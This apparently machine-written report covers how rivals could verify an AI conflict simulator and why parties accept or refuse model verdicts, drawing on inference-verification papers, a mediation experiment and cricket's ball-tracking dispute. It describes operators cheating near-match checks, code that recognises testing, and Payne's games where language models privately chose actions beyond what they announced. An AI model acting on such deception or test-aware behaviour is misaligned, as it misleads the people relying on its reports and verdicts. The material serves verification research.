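Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the researchers give a machine-checked proof that it should, provided that the compiler and some other components work correctly. It is slower than the ordinary modes. The researchers also note that a perfectly repeatable program can still be wrong.

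### Accepting a close match

Rivals with different hardware may have to accept runs that nearly match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an operator's text departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have written with the same random seed. In the paper's tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the method detected almost every case in which the operator had heavily compressed the model, usually using 100 to 500 tokens of text. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model running on mixed hardware, the simplest version of the test missed a small change in how randomly the model chose its words.

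The method is good at catching an operator that uses the wrong model throughout, but a conflict simulator's verdict may depend on a single number. A 98 per cent match allows honest copies of a 2,000-token run to differ in up to 40 places. A dishonest operator could try different tokens in those places and keep whichever run favoured its side. If it found 20 acceptable runs whose verdicts varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, it could gain about 3.7 points. Requiring an exact match prevents this, so rivals have a good reason to agree on the hardware as well as the software.

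An operator can also record fingerprints of the network's internal activity. The version that Karvonen and colleagues tested detected heavy compression from only two tokens. But an operator could write any text, feed it to the agreed model and record genuine fingerprints, so the fingerprints show only that the model read the text, not that it wrote it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that a leading fingerprint method, which checks only the last layer, misses some changes to the prompt, such as swapped names or adjectives. Changing "working" chips to "idle" ones in a description of an army could decide the verdict.

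### When the inputs must stay secret

A rival cannot repeat a run if it isn't allowed to see the other side's inputs. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its data from the computer's owner and signs a statement of which program it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers this the most robust defence against an operator that substitutes another model, and finds no software-only method that is reliable against a determined cheat. But the rivals would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a rival that designs chips could build in a backdoor.

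The other solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that shows, without revealing the sealed inputs, that the agreed program produced the verdict from them. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times the run itself. At that rate, a one-minute simulation would take 17 hours to a week to prove, and a one-day simulation about 3 to 27 years.

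This is impractical for a company that answers millions of questions, but rivals need only one verdict, and even a week of computing may be a small burden compared with a war. Proofs are also getting faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than an earlier one, partly because of better hardware. Its proofs do not yet keep anything secret, so it could not protect a secret weapon, but the paper cites another system that provides secrecy with similar overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that records a run in about 6 milliseconds, but it relies on weaker assumptions and reveals some of the network's internal values, which might give away something about the inputs.

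None of these methods shows that the sealed inputs are true, a limit that the UK–Norway inspection device also had.

### Checking the result instead of the software

Electronic voting machines pose a similar problem. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes that an unnoticed software fault should never be able to cause an undetectable change in an election result. Machines that scan paper ballots meet this standard because officials can count the ballots by hand, but touch-screen machines that keep only electronic records do not.

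In a later version of the paper, *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) explains why some common checks fall short. Confirming that a voting machine runs the certified software doesn't show that the software is free of errors, and comparing hashes has the same limit. Test votes can miss malicious code that recognises when it is being tested, just as spot checks of a simulator can miss a hidden rule.

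Parts of a conflict simulation could meet the standard:

| Part | How the rivals could expose a fault |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Count the factories and chips again, where inspectors can reach them |
| Calculation, simple formula | Work it out by hand |
| Calculation, trained network | Repeat it with independently written software |
| Random draw | Add the revealed numbers on paper |
| Reporting | Compare the announcement with their own results |
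| Win-probability model | No check possible without the war |

The last row is the exception because an election result only has to match the ballots, whereas a simulator is supposed to predict a war. The rivals could define the correct verdict as whatever the agreed formula gives for the agreed inputs. Checking the verdict would then be much like recounting votes, but it would not reveal a slanted formula. Rivest's definition has a similar gap. A voting machine that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters may influence voters, but it can still count their votes correctly.

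Rivest also accepts software that breaks ties differently, as long as the law allows each outcome. Rivals can't accept such differences in a random draw that decides the whole territory, so they need the exchange of secret digits.

He calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a faulty result without rerunning the election. Rivals could do this by saving the inputs and secret numbers and repeating the calculation, provided the loser has not yet handed over the territory. The EigenAI service allows a fixed period for challenges before a result becomes final. Rivals could adopt such a period, but a long one would give the loser time to prepare for war.

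## What makes parties accept or refuse a model's verdict in practice?

A rival that has checked every step of a run can still refuse the verdict. It may have found a real bias, suspect one it cannot find, or just dislike losing. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a party that dislikes a verdict will usually call it unfair. Most of the evidence comes from people, and in one laboratory experiment many refusals had none of these motives.

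### A neutral program that did not keep the peace

The experiment tested a theory by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*. Their mediator does not care who wins, knows only what the two sides tell her, and cannot force either to accept her proposal. In their model she still prevents as many wars as an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. She does it by hiding weakness. A strong side that knew its opponent was weak would rather fight than split the prize equally, so she hears each side in private and sometimes proposes an equal split to a strong side and a weak one. Like the program in the earlier example, she must also sometimes walk away when both claim to be strong, to keep weak sides honest. Hörner and colleagues concede that if she cannot commit herself to walking away, she may do no better than direct talks. (Fey and Ramsay found no such benefit from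 mediation because the secret in their model is the cost of war, not strength.)

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) used a computer as the mediator. They recruited 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, for 12 sessions. In each round, two players had to divide 100 points. The computer randomly made each player strong or weak and told them only their own type. If they fought, the prize shrank to 70 points. Two players of the same type then got 35 each, while a strong player got all 70 against a weak one.

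After ten practice rounds, everyone played under three arrangements:

- **Direct talk.** The players told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then each demanded a share or walked out.
- **Computer mediator.** The players sent the same messages privately to a program, which proposed a division or refused to mediate. Each player could reject a proposal.
- **Human mediator.** Another participant made the proposals and had no published rule to follow.

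Everyone played 20 rounds of each, and half the sessions met the computer before direct talk. A refusal to mediate or a single rejection meant conflict. The program's full rule stayed on the laboratory's screen throughout:

| What the players report | If half of players are strong | If a third are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 three times in four, otherwise refuses |
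| Both strong | 50–50 half the time, otherwise refuses | Always refuses |
| Predicted rate of peace | 87.5% | 78% |

The incentives are finely balanced. Take the sessions where half the players were strong, and suppose that everyone else is honest and accepts every proposal. A weak player then gets 43.75 points on average by telling the truth and 43.75 by claiming to be strong. A strong player who receives an offer of 50 cannot tell what the opponent reported, but can work out that the opponent is strong four times in seven. Conflict is therefore worth

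4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50,

the same as the offer. Nobody gains by lying or refusing, but nobody loses by it either.

The table shows how often weak players admitted that they were weak, and how often the players avoided conflict.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players truthful, half strong | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players truthful, a third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% |
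| Peace, half strong | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Peace, a third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common than direct talk did. Human mediators did slightly worse than either. In the half-strong sessions, when both players claimed to be strong, human mediators walked away 36 per cent of the time, while the computer would have done so half the time. This fits the earlier argument that a person who wants peace will struggle to carry out a rule that requires conflict.

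### Why players refused fair proposals

The participants had no obvious reason to think the computer was biased against them. Its rule treated both players identically, everyone could read the rule, and a program gains nothing when either side wins. Casella and colleagues explain the failure in other ways.

Publishing the rule fixed what the computer would do, but not how the players would respond. The same program has many equilibria, some far less peaceful than the best one. For example, if strong players expect other strong players to refuse an equal split, each does best by refusing too, even if everyone has told the truth.

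Hiding the opponent's strength also works only if everyone is completely honest. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent. Conflict is then worth about 50.3 to the strong player, so refusing is the better choice. In the experiment, far more than one weak player in ten lied, and strong players who had reported their strength honestly refused more than a third of their offers of 50.

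The players' mistakes also cost them very little. In the half-strong sessions, 93 per cent of participants playing as strong and 64 per cent of those playing as weak earned within 5 per cent of the most they could have earned against the others' actual behaviour. Their choices were clearly not random, but small departures from the best strategy together caused a lot of conflict. When only a third of players were strong, a strong player could claim to be weak, refuse whatever the computer proposed, and earn exactly as much as by being honest. Honest weak opponents then lost the 30 they might have received. The researchers suggest that some strong players may have wanted to decide for themselves when to fight.

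The researchers also describe a version of the half-strong program that never hides the opponent's report. Its predicted rate of peace is lower, 80 per cent instead of 87.5, but it is less fragile. If strong players are honest and expect each other to accept, an equal split remains worth accepting until three quarters of weak players lie. The researchers did not test this version. The program for the sessions with fewer strong players also hid nothing, and it fell well short of its prediction.

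The experiment mainly shows what can happen when a conflict simulator's verdict is not binding. A strong player who had committed to the program beforehand could not have refused the 50, though a weak player could still have lied without penalty. The program also conflicts with openness, because if the rivals could rerun it on both sides' inputs before deciding whether to accept, a strong rival would see that its opponent was weak.

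### Equal treatment and the feeling of it

Outside the laboratory, parties also judge how a mediator behaves towards them. *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard, 2019) surveyed the parties and mediators from 35 sessions at community mediation centres. Parties who thought the mediator treated both sides equally tended to see her as neutral and to be more satisfied. Parties also tended to see a mediator as neutral if she explained what she was doing, but her explanations were not significantly linked to their satisfaction.

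How equally the parties felt treated was not significantly related to who spoke first or how long each side talked. People may therefore feel unequally treated by a procedure that is equal by every observable measure, or fail to notice that a procedure is unequal. Human clients could likewise feel unequally treated by a simulator that passes the exchange test.

The survey is small, and nearly all the parties thought their mediator was neutral, so it provides little evidence about what people do once they suspect bias. It also cannot show whether the parties' sense of fairness came before their satisfaction, since someone who was happy with the session may have remembered the mediator as fair for that reason.

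### India's refusal of ball-tracking

Cricket has a long record of one party refusing a model that its rivals accepted. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits the pads on their legs and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three wooden posts behind them. Nobody can see where the ball would have gone, so software such as Hawk-Eye tracks it with several cameras and extends its path past the pad. Like a conflict simulator, the software predicts something that never happened. Under the Decision Review System (DRS), a team can challenge the umpire's decision, and an official then consults the software.

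India and Sri Lanka were the first to try the system, in July and August 2008. According to ESPNcricinfo's *Cricket's football* (2012), India made one successful challenge in three matches and Sri Lanka made 11. If each success had been equally likely to go to either team, India would have had one success or none only about three times in a thousand. The gap was therefore probably not luck, but it is weak evidence that the software was biased, because each team chose which decisions to challenge. In 2016, Ugra wrote in *How India learnt to stop worrying and (sort of) love the DRS* that Indian players still had to catch up in using the system.

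The Board of Control for Cricket in India (BCCI) refused the system for its next series against Sri Lanka in 2009. In June 2011 it accepted a compromise that made ball-tracking optional but required Hot Spot, an infrared camera system that shows whether the ball touched the bat. Hot Spot then proved inconclusive several times on India's tour of England, and by October the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, went back to letting the two boards in each series decide whether to use the system.

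Some of India's objections concerned specific weaknesses. Low frame rates made the predicted path less reliable, and an operator set the point of impact by hand and could miss a delivery altogether by failing to switch on the tracking. Other objections were harder to answer. ESPNcricinfo's *India to use DRS for England Tests* says that the board rarely explained its opposition in detail, and that captain MS Dhoni used to say India would use the system only when it was 100 per cent accurate. In January 2012 board president N. Srinivasan called ball-tracking faulty. Bleacher Report's *The BCCI and DRS* quotes him as saying that when he asked how certain it was, his own people told him he would have to take a "leap of faith".

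It was strange to demand perfection from the system when umpires made more mistakes without it. The ICC reported that the system had raised the share of correct decisions by about 4.5 percentage points, to 98.26 per cent, so a team that refused it accepted an error rate of about 6 per cent instead of 2. But India lost little by refusing, because its opponents played without the system, whereas a rival that refuses a simulator has to fight. A suspicious party also wants to know whom the remaining errors hurt, and the ICC's figure does not show that.

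### Two sets of independent tests

The ICC commissioned its own check of ball-tracking software in 2012. In NDTV's *ICC puts DRS technologies to the test*, the ICC's Dave Richardson said that both makers had stated how accurate their software was, and that a completely independent party would verify their claims. Edward Rosten, a computer vision specialist, examined the tracking from a recent series and found that it agreed with his own assessments in every case.

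India did not change its position. NDTV's *Research on Decision Review not shown to ICC* (2012) reports that Rosten's work had persuaded two ICC committees, but nobody presented it to the executive board, which never voted on the system. Wally Edwards, the chairman of Cricket Australia, said the Indians were willing to look at the research but sceptical, and that other countries were too. The ICC planned to send a delegation to show India the research. An attempt to demonstrate the technology during a visit to Australia in 2010–11 had fallen through because of what the Indian board called scheduling difficulties.

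A second project began in September 2014, when Anil Kumble and the ICC's Geoff Allardice met engineers from MIT. Kumble, who had a degree in mechanical engineering, had captained India in the 2008 series and now chaired the ICC's cricket committee. The engineers designed a swinging arm that could brush a ball against a bat repeatedly, to test the systems that detect light contact. To test ball-tracking, they used a frame crossed by laser beams, which recorded exactly where each ball passed.

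In *We're looking for some direction on how DRS is to be used*, Gollapudi (2016) interviewed Allardice about the ball-tracking trial. In Winchester that April, bowlers and a bowling machine sent 150 to 200 balls through the frame. No pad blocked the balls, so the testers could compare Hawk-Eye's projections with laser readings of where each ball actually went. Rosten had checked the software against his own assessments, but this trial checked it against the ball's measured path, and no such test exists for a conflict simulator.

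### What changed the board's mind

Allardice gave a presentation in Delhi on 19 October 2016. Two days later the board agreed to use the full system on trial against England, in a series starting on 9 November. BCCI's *Green light for DRS in Ind-Eng Test series* (2016) lists the reasons:

- Faster cameras would make the predicted path more accurate.
- Ultra Edge, a system that combines sound with video, would limit the operator's part in setting the point of impact. MIT had approved it.
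- Hawk-Eye now saved all its images, so an operator's slip would no longer lose a delivery.
- Extra cameras provided a backup if one failed.

Ugra reports that the camera speed rose from 75 frames a second in 2011 to 340. A ball moving at 30 metres a second travels 40 centimetres between images at the old speed and about 9 at the new one. If it hits the pad a metre after bouncing, the software now has about 11 images of its new path, up from two or three. India's doubts about the predicted path therefore had some basis, even if India also had other reasons for them.

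The board's president said Hawk-Eye had adopted all of India's recommendations, and the board reserved the right to decide on later series after seeing how the system performed. The board could therefore say its demands had been met, and it could still withdraw if the trial went badly. Ugra also treats the move from the broadcasters to a neutral laboratory as an important factor. By then Kumble was India's coach, and the new captain, Virat Kohli, had said publicly that the team wanted to consider the system.

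All of this changed within a few years, so one case cannot show which part mattered most. But an independent test with a perfect result was not enough in 2012. The later tests came with repairs the board had asked for, and someone it trusted was involved.

Accepting ball-tracking did not end suspicion of it. In January 2022, in Cape Town, South Africa were chasing 212 to win the series against India when an umpire gave their captain, Dean Elgar, out leg before wicket. Ball-tracking reversed the decision. *Whole country against 11 guys* (Moonda, 2022) reports that several Indian players publicly expressed anger at the host broadcaster, SuperSport. According to Firstpost, two of them appeared to accuse it of influencing the ball-tracking. The software came from Hawk-Eye, which also worked with India's own board.

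### Telling the causes apart

One way to find out why a party refuses a verdict is to see what ends the refusal. A party that objects to a real fault in the model should accept the model once someone fixes the fault. If the party suspects the model is unfair, good evidence of fairness should help. If it simply dislikes losing, it should have no complaint about the same model when it wins.

| Cause of refusal | What should end it | Evidence from cricket |
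|---|---|---|
| A real fault | Repairing it | India agreed to a trial after changes to the cameras and procedures |
| Suspicion | Evidence the party trusts | Rosten's test had no effect in 2012; the MIT tests seem to have helped in 2016 |
| Dislike of the result | A favourable verdict | India's players protested after a reversal that hurt them |

The faults in the first row were real, but nothing suggests that they favoured India's opponents, so they were errors and not bias. Saeed Ajmal, a Pakistani bowler, gives some support to the last row. At the 2011 World Cup, ball-tracking had saved India's Sachin Tendulkar from being out to him. Ajmal said in 2022 that India had called the system reliable then, and doubted it now only because the verdict had gone against them.

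Ajmal had his own grievance, and the inference is not certain. By Bayes' rule, an unwelcome verdict can reasonably raise suspicion of the model. A party that trusts a model when it wins and doubts it when it loses may therefore be acting in good faith, unless no evidence would change what it says. The other side can check this by asking beforehand what test result would satisfy the party. If the answer is "100 per cent accurate", no model can meet it, but a supplier can act on a request for faster cameras.

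The strong players who refused 50 points in the laboratory do not fit any row of the table. They could accept that the program was fair and still expect to do at least as well by fighting, so more evidence of its neutrality would not have changed their minds.

### How far models believe a rival

Language models also judge whom to believe. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model publicly announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ. The models also rated their rivals' credibility. The games had no mediator, so they show only how models treat a rival's own signals.

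The models' credibility ratings broadly matched how often their rivals did what they had announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and their rivals rated them highly credible in about half of their assessments. Gemini did so only half the time, and its rivals rated it highly credible in 21 per cent of their assessments.

But a model with a good average record could still behave differently when the stakes rose. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once a game reached nuclear threats or attacks, most of Claude's actions went further than it had announced. Its rivals still rated it "not credible" only 8 per cent of the time.

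Models could also notice a danger and fail to act on it. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern when it predicted a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that such empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

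These results apply most directly to a simulator's inputs, because an agent may believe what a rival declares about its own forces if that rival has been honest about small matters in the past. A dishonest builder could exploit the same weakness by supplying fair verdicts in minor disputes and a rigged one when a whole territory is at stake.

### What could carry over to AI agents

The findings that depend on payoffs should carry over best to AI agents. An agent offered 50 points under the half-strong program would face the same calculation as a student, and might follow it more strictly. In theory, once some weak players lie, strong players should refuse every such offer, but in the experiment they accepted most of them. If strong players had refused them all and everyone else's behaviour had stayed the same, the frequencies reported by Casella and colleagues imply that peace would have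 fallen from 55 per cent to about 37 per cent. Better reasoning could therefore produce more conflict, and would help only if the agents were also reliably honest or could prove their strength.

Agents that can predict each other well might settle more easily on the most peaceful equilibrium, but they might equally settle on one where strong agents always refuse, since that is also stable. The published rule does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

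Anger at a verdict is less certain to carry over to AI agents. An agent that cares only about territory gains nothing from resentment, but language models learn from human writing and could pick up human reactions to losing. Payne's games do not show whether they do, because his models did not have to accept anyone's verdict. A rival could test for this by giving copies of an agent the same simulator and evidence, changing only who wins, and comparing how often they call the simulator unfair. Some of the difference could be reasonable suspicion, so the rival would need to compare it with the difference Bayes' rule would justify.

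India came to accept the system partly because its board could try it for one series and leave if unhappy. Rival agents may not have that option, because a verdict that awards a territory leaves no later round in which to withdraw. They could instead try the simulator on small disputes, but they would learn about its accuracy only from disputes whose real outcome they could observe. Even then, a clean record at low stakes would not rule out a simulator built to behave differently at high stakes.
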